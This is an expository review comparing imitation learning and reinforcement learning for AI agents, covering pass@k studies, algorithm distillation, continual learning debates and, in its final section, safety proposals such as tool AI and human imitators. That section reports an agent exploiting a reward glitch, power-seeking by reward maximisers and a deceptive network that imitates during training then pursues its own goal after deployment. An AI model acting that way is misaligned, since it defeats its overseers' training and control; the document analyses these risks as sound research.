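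The numbers are too small to establish that RL affected reach. If it had no effect and gains and losses were equally likely, six changed questions would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. The evidence that RL beats imitation is stronger. RL solved nine chained questions that imitation did not, and imitation solved one that RL did not. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time.

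A model may be able to answer a question that it gets wrong 64 times. If it has a 1% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, it will fail all 64 more than half the time. A language model that samples its words at random also gives almost any answer some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it could produce nearly anything. A claim about what a model can answer is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts, and the dispute is partly about how rare a success can be and still count.

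The RL model was also slightly worse on a single attempt at chained questions, answering 33.5% correctly compared with 36.3% for the starting model. This is odd because the training rewarded individual attempts. It may mean that the training was too short or didn't carry over well to new questions. The experiment used only one search tool, and each question came with ten paragraphs to search. The starting model had already been through post-training, so the study compares more RL with less, rather than RL with pretraining alone.

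### Why imitation and RL change a model differently

Zhai and colleagues think RL shifts probability towards strategies that the starting model already had, which is close to Yue and colleagues' explanation. In 64 attempts at a chained question, the starting model used 40 different series of searches on average, the RL model 45, and the imitator only 15. The RL model needed no more searches than the starting model but more often got a correct answer from them. It is less clear what had improved. The RL model's reasoning was less predictable to the starting model than its searches were, but when the researchers combined one model's searches with the other's reasoning, the searches and the reasoning both seemed to contribute a little.

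A derivation that Jiang and colleagues present helps to explain the difference. Write x for the task, y for a complete answer and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives it. Both methods adjust the model in the direction

average of w(y) × ∇ log π(y | x), over answers y that the model itself produces,

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the model's parameters that makes answer y more likely. In RL, the weight w(y) is the reward. In imitation, w(y) is 1/π(y | x) for the demonstrated answer and zero for every other answer.

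Imitation can teach a model something it almost never does, while RL mostly strengthens what the model already does occasionally. Suppose a model gives the demonstrated answer once in 1,000 attempts. Imitation assigns that answer a weight of 1,000, so it pulls the model towards the answer just as if the answer were common. In RL with a reward of 1 for success, the model would usually have to try many times before it learned anything. In eight attempts, it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once, compared with 57% for a model that succeeds one time in ten.

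RL rewards equally good answers equally, but imitation gives no credit for one that differs from the demonstration. This may be why the imitator lost so much of its variety and some of its ability to answer chained questions. The poor result might also come from the demonstrations, which the researchers constructed from notes instead of recording a skilled agent.

Prediction can expand the range of problems a model can solve when the recordings it learns from come from a stronger model. The Alice AI Team's model solved 33.3% of the problems in a 2026 mathematics competition within 32 attempts before the final stage of pretraining, and 96.7% afterwards. Part of this gain probably came simply from learning to write long solutions. When the team gave both versions the same fine-tuning, the later one was only 3.8 percentage points ahead on a similar competition with one attempt per problem.

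### What RL adds in practice

Qin and colleagues compared two of the base models they tested with the post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. Post-training raised MiMo-V2.5's success rate on one attempt from 37.7% to 74.0%, well above the 59.4% that the base model achieved in eight attempts. Qwen3.5-35B rose from 34.2% to 49.4%, below the 56.2% that its base model achieved in eight attempts. Qwen's gain could therefore come from more consistently solving tasks that its base model could already sometimes solve. MiMo's gain seems too large for that explanation, unless its base model would keep solving new tasks after the eighth attempt. Neither gain isolates the effect of RL, because the post-trained models used an ordinary scaffold instead of ASAP and post-training can include imitation as well as RL.

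Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OPENFORGE RL*, separated imitation from RL. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters to do everyday office work, such as reading email and updating a helpdesk ticket. The model first imitated 892 successful trajectories from a stronger model, then practised 343 tasks with RL. They tested it on the ClawEval benchmark with four scaffolds. Each cell in the table gives pass@1, then pass@3.

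| Scaffold | Before training | After imitation | After imitation and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 26.1% / 39.8% | 36.2% / 52.1% | 45.1% / 55.9% |
| ZeroClaw | 32.5% / 44.7% | 44.5% / 66.5% | 48.5% / 67.1% |
| OpenClaw | 11.4% / 19.3% | 16.7% / 24.2% | 20.9% / 27.8% |
| Codex | 12.2% / 18.6% | 21.1% / 35.4% | 32.5% / 51.5% |

With the simple loop, RL mostly made the agent more reliable. The share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose by ten percentage points, from 21.7% to 31.7%, while the share it solved at least once in three attempts (pass@3) rose by only 3.8 points. Imitation had improved pass@3 more than the share solved all three times. With Codex, where the agent had to learn about its special tools from text files and run them through a command line, RL also raised pass@3 by 16 points. Three attempts are too few to show whether the agent had been unable to solve those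 additional tasks before RL or just unlikely to.

Yu and colleagues also compared 100 trajectories from before and after RL. With ZeroClaw, the trained agent used the general command line for 13.9% of its tool calls, down from 22.6%, and used the tools designed for each job more often. With Codex, it more often checked its work by rereading a record it had just changed. It also recovered from errors more often, but error recovery remained its weakest ability. They suspect that RL alone may not be enough to teach it and that agents may need training data made for the purpose.

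They measure recovery as the share of attempts that succeed despite at least one failed command. Errors are probably more common on hard tasks, so a low figure partly reflects how hard those tasks are. The demonstrations may also have held the agent back. They included only successful attempts, so, like recordings of good drivers, they may have shown few of the situations that a weaker agent gets into.

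The post-trained models in Qin and colleagues' study recovered from failed tests more often than their base models. After a failed test, Qwen3.5-35B made another valid change to its code in 64% of cases, compared with 32% for its base model, and MiMo-V2.5 did so in 57%, compared with 28%. The post-trained MiMo also almost always finished with some change to the code, while its base model made none in 35% of attempts.

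An agent could also learn about its mistakes without a reward. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) proposes that agents learn from what happens after their own actions. Like the version of Mirror that learned Minecraft's controls from its own play, such an agent interacts with its environment but doesn't learn by trial and error.

Yu and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter agent to use a computer. Imitation brought its success rate on OSWorld-Verified to 34.4%, and RL raised it to 37.7%. RL helped more on WebVoyager, a test of web browsing, raising the rate from 61.5% to 72.3%. Leading agents score much higher, with Claude Fable 5, for example, reaching 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified. Jiang and colleagues found that researchers increasingly combine demonstrations with RL, so the leading agents probably owe their skill to both. But nobody has published an experiment that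 separates the effects of the two in agents this capable.

### Having a simulator and knowing how to use it

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether agents can use a good predictor to foresee the results of their actions. They gave nine vision-language models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. Before each move, an agent could try an action in a copy of the environment. The copy behaved exactly like the original, so its predictions were always right.

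Even so, six of the nine models did worse on average when they had the simulator, and one did equally well. The other two, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, improved by only one or two percentage points. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of tasks. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of them, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate before acting, average performance fell on all four kinds of task.

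The agents often simulated the same thing repeatedly, changed their plans without making progress or misread the result. In the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated action also uses up one of the agent's limited steps, so some of the loss may simply come from agents having fewer real moves left after simulating a lot.

The simulator did help in some cases. GPT-5 crossed the frozen lake in 89% of attempts with it and 77% without it. V-JEPA 2 also used predictions successfully to control a robot, but ordinary program code set how many actions it compared and when it stopped. The agents in this study had to make those decisions themselves. Qian and colleagues suggest teaching them this skill with demonstrations, followed by RL that rewards useful simulations. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may already do better.

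### Does learning to act make prediction worse?

RL might also damage an agent's initial predictive ability. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. They measured *perplexity*, a model's average uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

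The RLHF models predicted text worse than their base models on all kinds of text tested, including conversations with assistants. This difference remained after further training on the same kinds of text. The RLHF models were better only at predicting their own writing. On that writing, they gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with less than 70% for the base models.

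Their answers also followed a kind of outline. When Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to the same question, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60 of them on average. Many answers shared several long phrases in the same order, with more varied text between them. Answers from the base models shared no such structure, even when the researchers adjusted the settings to make the overall variety of wording similar.

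Li and colleagues argue that this trade-off may be fundamental. An agent carrying out a long plan has to be able to count on its own later actions. For instance, a writer who promises to explain three differences needs to be fairly sure of getting to the third. But a model predicting other people's text has to allow for all the ways they might continue. Training that makes a model's actions more predictable could therefore make it worse at predicting what other people write.

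The experiment shows that the trade-off existed in these models, but not that every agent must have it. RLHF rewards answers that people like, while the RL in Zhai and colleagues' experiment rewarded only correct ones. Their RL model used slightly more varied searches than the model it started from and solved as many mathematics problems, while the imitator's searches became much more alike. This suggests that a loss of variety depends on how developers train an agent. The evidence is only indirect, because Zhai and colleagues did not measure how well the models predicted ordinary text. Developers can also avoid the trade-off by using separate models for prediction and action, as Li and colleagues propose.

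## Learning to experiment and to keep learning by watching

Most of the agents described so far learned a skill in training and then used it. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent also has to find out what affects what, and may have to keep learning for a long time. Recordings seem a poor way to teach this, because observation often can't separate cause from correlation. Suppose a machine's records show that its fan runs whenever its motor is hot. The heat may switch on the fan, a faulty fan may heat the motor, or a heavy load may cause both. The records could look the same in all three cases, but an engineer who switches on the fan by hand and watches the temperature can rule some of them out.

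A recording can also show the engineer doing this. A passive learner might copy the procedure and later use it on machines that aren't in any of its recordings.

### Copying an experimenter

Lampinen and colleagues tested this with behavioural cloning. Their simplest task has five variables, A to E, which affect each other in a different way in each episode. An episode has two phases:

1. *Explore.* In each of five steps, the agent sets one variable and sees what happens to all five.
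2. *Exploit.* The agent learns which variable it should make as large as possible, and chooses what to set to achieve this.

The expert program sets each of the five variables once in a fixed order, starting with one chosen at random, and uses the results to choose the best action in the second phase.

D never affected E in the training data, even indirectly, but in the test episodes the strongest influence on E came from D or passed through it. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so nothing in its design implied that D could affect E just as A could affect B. It still earned close to the maximum reward. Simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E or relying on correlations, could have earned some of this reward. But the network's choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched any of these rules.

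The exploration was easy to copy because the expert always tested every variable in the same order. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the expert tested only those. The network learned to test the marked variables, even in combinations it had never seen, but it did not have to decide for itself which variables were worth testing. More impressively, it could interpret experiments whose outcomes differed from anything in its training.

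In another task, the agent sees objects that differ in colour, shape and texture, and earns a reward for picking up the odd one out. Only one of the three properties counts in each episode, and the agent has to discover which. In each of three trials, it can use a magic wand to change an object, for example to make it the only square one, and then pick it up to see whether it earns a reward. The agent learned to experiment this way from recordings, but it learned more readily when it also had to predict written explanations, such as that shape was the property that counted.

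Explanations also helped when the recordings were ambiguous. In one experiment, the rewarded object in the training data was always unique in all three properties, so it was impossible to tell from the actions and rewards which property mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

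Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three properties mattered. Chinchilla could solve episodes in which the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers selected the examples that worked best on the first two properties, so the result shows what the model could do with a very good prompt.

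These agents learned from data that contained experiments and their results, and they could experiment themselves once deployed. Their worlds were small, with few possible actions and no feedback loops. In the first two tasks, the agents never ran out of new training examples. Language models have similar material to learn from, since scientific papers and accounts of debugging also describe experiments, often with explanations. It is less clear how well the method works when nobody has defined the possible experiments in advance.

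### An expert who already knows the answer

Copying can go wrong if the expert knows something the recordings leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, so the expert always opens the right box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told.

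A model trained on these recordings correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because in its training data the prize was always in the chosen box. Its real chance is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

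The mistake becomes more serious when the model has to act repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues give an example with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Write θ for the best machine, a for the machine the imitator plays and o for the result. An imitator that treats its own play like the expert's updates its beliefs by

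P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle factor is the mistake. It would be right for the expert, who is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one. But the imitator chose without knowing which machine was best, so its choice contains no information about θ.

Suppose the imitator begins with a 20% belief in each machine and happens to play number 3. Its belief that number 3 is the best then becomes:

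| Result | With the middle factor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No payout | 33% | 8% |
| Payout | 82% | 43% |

With the middle factor, losing on machine 3 makes the imitator more confident that machine 3 is the best. The loss divides machine 3's odds of being the best, relative to each other machine, by three, but the imitator's own choice multiplies them by six, so the odds double. In one simulated run with this factor, the imitator played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. In another, it also settled on a wrong machine. In three runs without the middle factor, the imitator tried several machines, then played the best one in 14 of the 15 final rounds, counting the last five of each run.

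The remedy is for the agent to treat its own actions as *interventions*, which means learning from their results but not from the fact that it chose them. This is hard to teach a network from recordings alone. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act during training while an expert who knows the answer shows what they would have done at each step. This resembles DAgger but solves a different problem. DAgger helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion remains even when the learner predicts the expert perfectly. Self-delusion also differs from the brake-light mistake in driving, in which a policy relies on the wrong part of its input.

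A language model can run into the same problem when it continues a text it partly wrote. If it guesses a fact and then reads its guess as if a knowledgeable person had written it, it may repeat the guess with more confidence. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text makes the situation clear.

Lampinen and colleagues' agents avoided the problem because their expert began each episode without knowing the answer. The expert tested the variables in the same way whatever the connections were, so the learner could not infer the connections from its choice of tests. The learner could also see all the information the expert used later. Recordings of someone discovering an answer are therefore safer to imitate than recordings of someone who already knows it.

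### Predicting a whole learning history

An RL algorithm starts out knowing nothing about its task, so a record of its training shows a learner finding things out. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a network to predict such records. The method has three steps:

1. Run an RL algorithm on many related tasks until it performs well on each, and save everything it does from the first clumsy attempts onwards.
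2. Train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the actions, observations and rewards that came before it, including those from earlier episodes.
3. Freeze the network and let it act in a new task, with its own recent attempts as input.

Training works as in behavioural cloning, except that the history now covers several episodes. The original algorithm keeps improving, so its next action is usually a little better than its earlier ones. To predict that action, the network has to infer from the history how the policy will improve. If it can also do this with its own attempts, it will get better at a new task without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning*.

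In one test, called Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid and gets a reward when it reaches an invisible goal. The goal stays in the same place across episodes, so the agent can find it once and then return. In a harder version, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. Fewer than 2,000 of these appeared in training. A third test uses a three-dimensional maze that the agent sees as images.

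The network improved over successive episodes in all three. A similar network trained only on expert play mostly failed to explore. The input had to cover about two to four episodes for the network to learn a nearly optimal strategy. It also learned new tasks from less experience than the original RL algorithm needed, although that algorithm did slightly better in the end.

Laskin and colleagues also used slot machines. The better machines nearly always had odd numbers in training and even numbers in the test. The network did almost as well as the rule it had learned to imitate, which favours machines that have paid well or that the player has seldom tried. It had therefore learned more than a preference for odd numbers.

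### Did the network learn to learn?

The blog post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* offers a simpler explanation for these results. In Dark Room, the tasks differ only in where the goal is. An agent can do well by wandering until it gets a reward and then returning to the same place, which is far simpler than a general RL algorithm. This would also explain why the network trained on experts failed. Experts always reach the goal, so their records contain no examples of what to do after an attempt without a reward. The post suggests a stronger test in which an agent trained on Dark Room would have to learn a clearly different task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

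Despite this objection, the result shows that the network had learned to search and to use what it found, because it had to find goals in new places. But a procedure for finding a hidden square is much narrower than a procedure for learning any task.

*Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) later applied Algorithm Distillation to a wider range of tasks, covering several kinds of control at once. The resulting model adapted well on its training tasks, but its performance on new ones was limited, according to the follow-up, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026). *Vintix II* switched to a method that shows the network some experience of a task and trains it to predict what a skilled demonstrator would do there. It used 209 training tasks, including robot control, driving and heating systems, and held back 46 others.

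When the second model received demonstrations of a new task, it reached 78% to 102% of the demonstrator's score in four of the ten areas. This shows that it could work out a new task from examples, which is easier than discovering a solution by trial and error. The scores can't show whether such a model would keep improving after matching its demonstrator.

A network that imitates a learning algorithm also copies its weaknesses. RL algorithms often change their policies slowly to keep training stable, and *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) notes that imitators copy this slowness. To address this, the paper also trains the network to predict the results of actions, so that it can plan instead of only copying. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight in training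 to actions that turned out better than expected. On slot-machine problems, its model matched the best known algorithms despite training on records of poor play.

What a network learns also depends on the kind of learning history it is trained on. Real histories take a lot of resources to collect, so some researchers make artificial ones by adding less and less noise to an expert's actions. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a network trained on such histories did poorly in unfamiliar versions of a grid task with obstacles, and attributed this to the lack of real learning in the data. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, warns that histories from tasks that never change may not teach a network to notice when a task changes.

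*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) introduced a teacher designed to produce more useful histories. In earlier tests with limits on unsafe behaviour, networks trained by Algorithm Distillation had rarely reached the goal in a simulated car task and had scored below zero in two running tasks. Kwon and colleagues point out that ordinary RL histories show a policy improving, but don't show low-risk ways to search for something hidden. Their teacher searches more cautiously when it has less of its safety budget left. After its first reward or penalty, it switches to an expert policy that uses what it has found. The teacher sees only what the student will see, so the student doesn't learn to imitate actions that depend on information it won't have.

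They also added a short corrective formula outside the network. After each episode, it compares the agent's unsafe behaviour with its budget and makes risky actions more or less likely in the next episode. This reduced average unsafe behaviour in all five test environments but lowered average reward in four. The network's weights stayed the same, and the extra adaptation came from a rule the researchers had written.

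### The argument against imitating long-term learning

In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that none of this amounts to open-ended *continual learning*, the kind that turns a 15-year-old into a leading expert over 20 years, or a randomly initialised network into a champion at Go. Such learners develop new ways of understanding their subject, and each new idea makes others possible. They can also discover things nobody has shown them.

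Byrnes asks what would happen if a transformer watched a Q-learning network learn the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it has to continue where the Q-learning network stopped. Byrnes expects the transformer to imitate the play it has seen, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves as the Q-learning network would.

The reason is that the two networks store what they learn in different places. The Q-learning network changes its weights after each batch of experience, and each change builds on earlier ones. The transformer has to reproduce the effect of these changes with fixed weights, using only the temporary numbers it computes as it reads its input. Byrnes accepts that a network can imitate a few weight updates this way, and that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could imitate millions. But he thinks the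 only practical way for a real network to reproduce the effect of millions of updates is to carry them out, and a system that does this is no longer just imitating.

A transformer's structure makes the problem worse. It produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and within that pass each layer can build only on the layers below it. If a network had 100 layers and each could simulate one weight update, it could simulate at most 100 updates in a row before producing a token.

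Byrnes illustrates this with a model that has never seen linear algebra. Developers would remove the subject, and everything that depends on it, from the training text, then give the trained model several linear algebra textbooks as input and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. To understand eigenvectors, it would first have to understand matrices and how to multiply them, and it would have to work all this out again for every token it writes. A student would also find the books unintelligible at first, but after some weeks the early chapters would be familiar and the later ones would start to make sense.

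The argument also bears on Algorithm Distillation. Byrnes distinguishes learning a solution from a teacher from learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to find a monster's weak point, and then beats the monster in two, has learned how to beat that monster but not how to find weak points. The networks in Laskin and colleagues' experiments had trained on histories that continued until the original algorithm performed well, so the networks' faster learning doesn't show that they could have discovered a better strategy than any they had seen. Byrnes raises the same objection to *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which uses a different type of network that can handle longer histories.

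The slot machines are a partial exception, because there the network imitated a complete learning rule and applied it to new machines. But that rule needs little more than a count of plays and winnings for each machine, so it is much easier to simulate than millions of changes to a network's weights.

### Notes, memory and further training

One reply to Byrnes is that a language model can write things down. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so a conclusion that took all its layers to reach is available to the first layer when it writes the next token. A long chain of reasoning can therefore exceed the limit on consecutive steps, which applies only to each token. A model might write an explanation of matrices that suits how it processes text, then use it to understand eigenvectors. RL could train it to write better notes and to notice when an explanation hasn't helped.

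Byrnes answers that such notes are just another textbook. The model still has to make sense of them from scratch for each new token, and the original books already contain good explanations. Even if a student could send her finished notes back in time to herself, he argues, she would still need weeks to learn the subject. The disagreement is partly about how much a good explanation can reduce the processing a new concept requires. Notes could support a long series of discoveries if a few sentences can make a new concept as easy to use as a familiar one, but the model will eventually get stuck if each concept takes a lot of processing however good the explanation.

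Another approach is to give the network a better memory. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, added a second network that repeatedly compresses older experience into a fixed number of tokens. They tested it on slot machines, with an interruption of meaningless steps halfway through. The interruptions lasted 50 steps in the training histories, but the new system still did as well as the rule it imitated when they lasted 100 and 200 steps. An ordinary version with a long input did much worse. In the key-and-door task, however, a weak original algorithm limited the new system's performance.

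This shows that a network can learn to keep useful information for longer than its training required. It does not answer Byrnes's main objection, because remembering which machine pays best is much easier than building a new field of knowledge. A network with a very large memory could in principle store another network's weights there and update them at each step. Byrnes agrees that this is possible but doubts that training would ever produce it or that it would run efficiently.

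The third reply is to change the weights after all. Developers could let a model work on a problem, collect its notes and successful attempts, and fine-tune it on them every few weeks or months. Andrew Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* discusses this, along with ways to train a model to behave as if an earlier text were still in its input. He thinks that combining notes, retrieval of past experience and regular fine-tuning may be enough, and that cost is often the main obstacle. He also thinks something more basic may be missing, since people have no sharp boundary between short-term and long-term learning.

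Researchers in continual learning used to worry that training on a new task would erase earlier skills. Lampinen argues that this is much less of a problem in large pretrained models, which go through several very different stages of training without losing what they learned. He thinks a greater weakness is that their existing knowledge does little to help them learn a new field. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models do not yet benefit from what they know as much as one might expect. He adds that a model may be able to reach new insights in mathematics without this ability.

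Regular fine-tuning would not contradict Byrnes's claim about imitation, because the continuing improvement would come from the program that collects the data and updates the weights. The training would also no longer be passive prediction, since the model would learn from data its own actions had produced. But the claim would matter less in practice, because developers could start with a passively trained model and add a fairly simple training loop, provided the loop kept producing new knowledge and did not just reinforce the model's mistakes. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own text as if people had written it will only confirm its errors, so the loop would need some outside check, such as the results of experiments.

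### Experiments that could decide

Byrnes proposes a test of Algorithm Distillation that needs fairly few resources. Researchers would stop recording the original algorithm well before it reached its best performance, train a network on these shortened histories, and let the network continue in the same environment. If the network had learned how to learn, its score should keep rising past the highest score in its training data, as the original algorithm's would. To pass, it would have to go on improving or find strategies that never appeared in the histories. A small lead would not be enough, because a network can outperform what it imitates just by making fewer random mistakes, as the chess networks did.

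The linear algebra experiment would test the replies more directly if researchers compared three copies of the same model. They could give one copy only the textbooks, let a second write and reread its own notes without a time limit, and regularly fine-tune a third on its notes. The questions would need to involve increasingly long chains of new concepts. If the second copy kept up with the third as the chains grew, notes would be a good substitute for changing the weights. If it fell further behind, Byrnes would be right about frozen networks, but fine-tuning would still help overcome their limits. If both got stuck, periodic fine-tuning in this form would not be enough.

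Removing linear algebra from the training data would be difficult because it appears in so many fields, such as statistics, physics and computer graphics. Training a large model from scratch for one experiment would also be expensive. Researchers could instead invent a formal subject in which each definition depends on earlier ones, and test an existing model on it. They could then control how many new concepts each question required, but they would have to ensure that the subject was not just a familiar one under new names.

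## Safety proposals built on tools and imitators of humans

Some safety researchers would prefer advanced AI systems not to learn by trial and error, because an agent trained on rewards learns whatever earns them. OpenAI's Minecraft agent, for example, used a glitch to collect the reward for a crafting table it had not made. The same tendency could be dangerous in a far more capable agent. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which reward-maximising policies tend to gain power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals. It adds that an agent can be almost certain of its future reward only if it controls whatever might interfere with that reward, including people.

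A model trained only to predict recordings is not rewarded for what happens after it answers, so its training does less to encourage deceiving people or seeking control over them. The model can still imitate a person who does these things. Several safety proposals build on such models, and they differ greatly in how much skill the model must learn from prediction.

### Tools that only advise

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers build powerful AI systems as tools instead of agents. He described both as programs that use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely results and some alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores possible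 routes and displays the best one, but it isn't designed to make the driver take that route, so misleading people would serve no purpose.

A tool might need more data, and collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky answers that the tool can report which data would help and let people decide whether to collect them. People could later drop some of these checks if the tool's suggestions proved reliable.

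Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that a program which only makes suggestions is easy to describe in English but hard to specify safely. No program can check every possible plan for a hard problem, so its suggestion depends on how it searches as well as on its stated goal. People may also be unable to check the suggestion. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted.

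Developers could require the tool to explain its plans, but they would have to define a good explanation. A program that scores explanations by what users do next might favour a false one if it leads users to do what scores well. This danger arises only if the program chooses explanations for their effect on users, which Google Maps does not do. Answers that people can't check are a more widespread problem. A laboratory could test the protein, but it would have to test every such answer.

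Karnofsky's proposal also relies on nobody adding a step that carries out the tool's suggestions. A short scaffold is enough to add that step to a language model, as Qin and colleagues' tests of base models showed. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan a tool can find may be to let the AI act, because the AI may be its user's most effective resource.

### Do agents learn more than tools?

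In 2016 the essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would choose agents over tools for two reasons, one of them economic. A person who has to approve every decision slows the system down. If the checking takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. The checks may also stop improving the decisions. When people and chess programs first played together as teams, the people chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting mistakes the opposing team's human players made.

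The economic claim has held up well, since AI companies now train their leading models to write software and operate computers. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly attributes this to the companies' users wanting agents.

The other claim is that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose their own data, calculations and experiments. Suppose a learner wants to find, to within a degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees above which a machine fails. It would need records of on the order of a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten tests if it could choose each temperature, because it could keep halving the remaining range.

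Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool. That argument doesn't show how large the agent's advantage would be, but the combination lock and the gains from practice in StarCraft suggest that it can be very large.

However, Gwern counts many things as actions, including a network's choice of which parts of its input to focus on. Language models learn to make this choice through prediction alone, and a tool can make it too because it doesn't affect the outside world. A tool in Karnofsky's sense lacks only the ability to run experiments in the world.

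A tool can still learn from experiments that others have run, as the chess network by Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish's search and the robot policy π0.7 learned from a practised robot's attempts. In both cases something had to try out different moves, but the system that learned the skill didn't have to do so itself. If a tool needs an experiment that nobody has done, it can suggest one and wait for people to run it. Waiting takes time, so the learning claim is largely a form of the economic one.

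To give good advice on a new problem, a tool has to predict the results of actions that people have rarely taken. If it learned only from fixed data, it could badly overestimate how well those actions would work, as Q-learning did in Atari games. Penalising unfamiliar plans would reduce this risk, but the tool would then rarely suggest anything new. Prediction alone is probably enough to advise on well-recorded problems, such as choosing a route, but more original plans would need testing.

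### Imitators of people

A developer could instead train a system to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that even a very advanced imitator would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained control over all of humanity, and very few people would let humanity die out if they had that control. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and a program that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a person.

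Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments against this view, most of which involve part of the network taking over the system's behaviour for its own ends. In one, based on work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, this part makes the network imitate people during training so that training won't change it, then pursues its own goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter reply that the network would still need another part to do the imitating. The deceptive part would only approve the result every time, so training would tend to replace it with something more useful. They concede that this reply is inconclusive because it depends on the network's design.

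Yudkowsky argues that accurate prediction requires decisions about what to calculate next, and that the part of the network making these decisions might try to gain control over people and resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that these decisions have only ever affected the calculation. The simplest model of the decisions' effects therefore leaves out the outside world, and the network has no evidence for a more complicated model.

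These replies make it less likely that an imitator would develop a dangerous goal, but the main argument also assumes that the imitator copies people well in every situation that matters. No recording shows a person with the power to take over the world, so an imitator has little data on what people would do with that power. Imitators often do badly in unfamiliar situations, as cloned driving policies do. The argument also covers only extinction, and an accurate imitation of a criminal could do a lot of harm without causing extinction.

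Cohen and Hutter think governments will have to restrict highly capable agents that plan over the long term, and that applying the same strict rules to imitators could stall this effort.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that handles unfamiliar situations more safely. It begins with a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following and assigns each a probability, which it updates as it sees more of the demonstrator's actions. At each step, it does the following:

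1. It keeps only the policies that are still reasonably probable.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these policies gives.
3. It takes each action with that probability, and uses any probability left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

With h for the history so far, it takes action a with probability

p(a) = min π(a | h), over the policies π that it has kept,

and asks for help with probability 1 − Σ p(a).

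Suppose the imitator has kept two policies for a driver who sees an amber light. Under one, the driver brakes 90% of the time and accelerates 10% of the time. Under the other, the driver brakes 60% of the time and accelerates 40% of the time. The imitator brakes 60% of the time, accelerates 10% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. If either policy gave accelerating a probability of zero, the imitator would never accelerate without asking for help.

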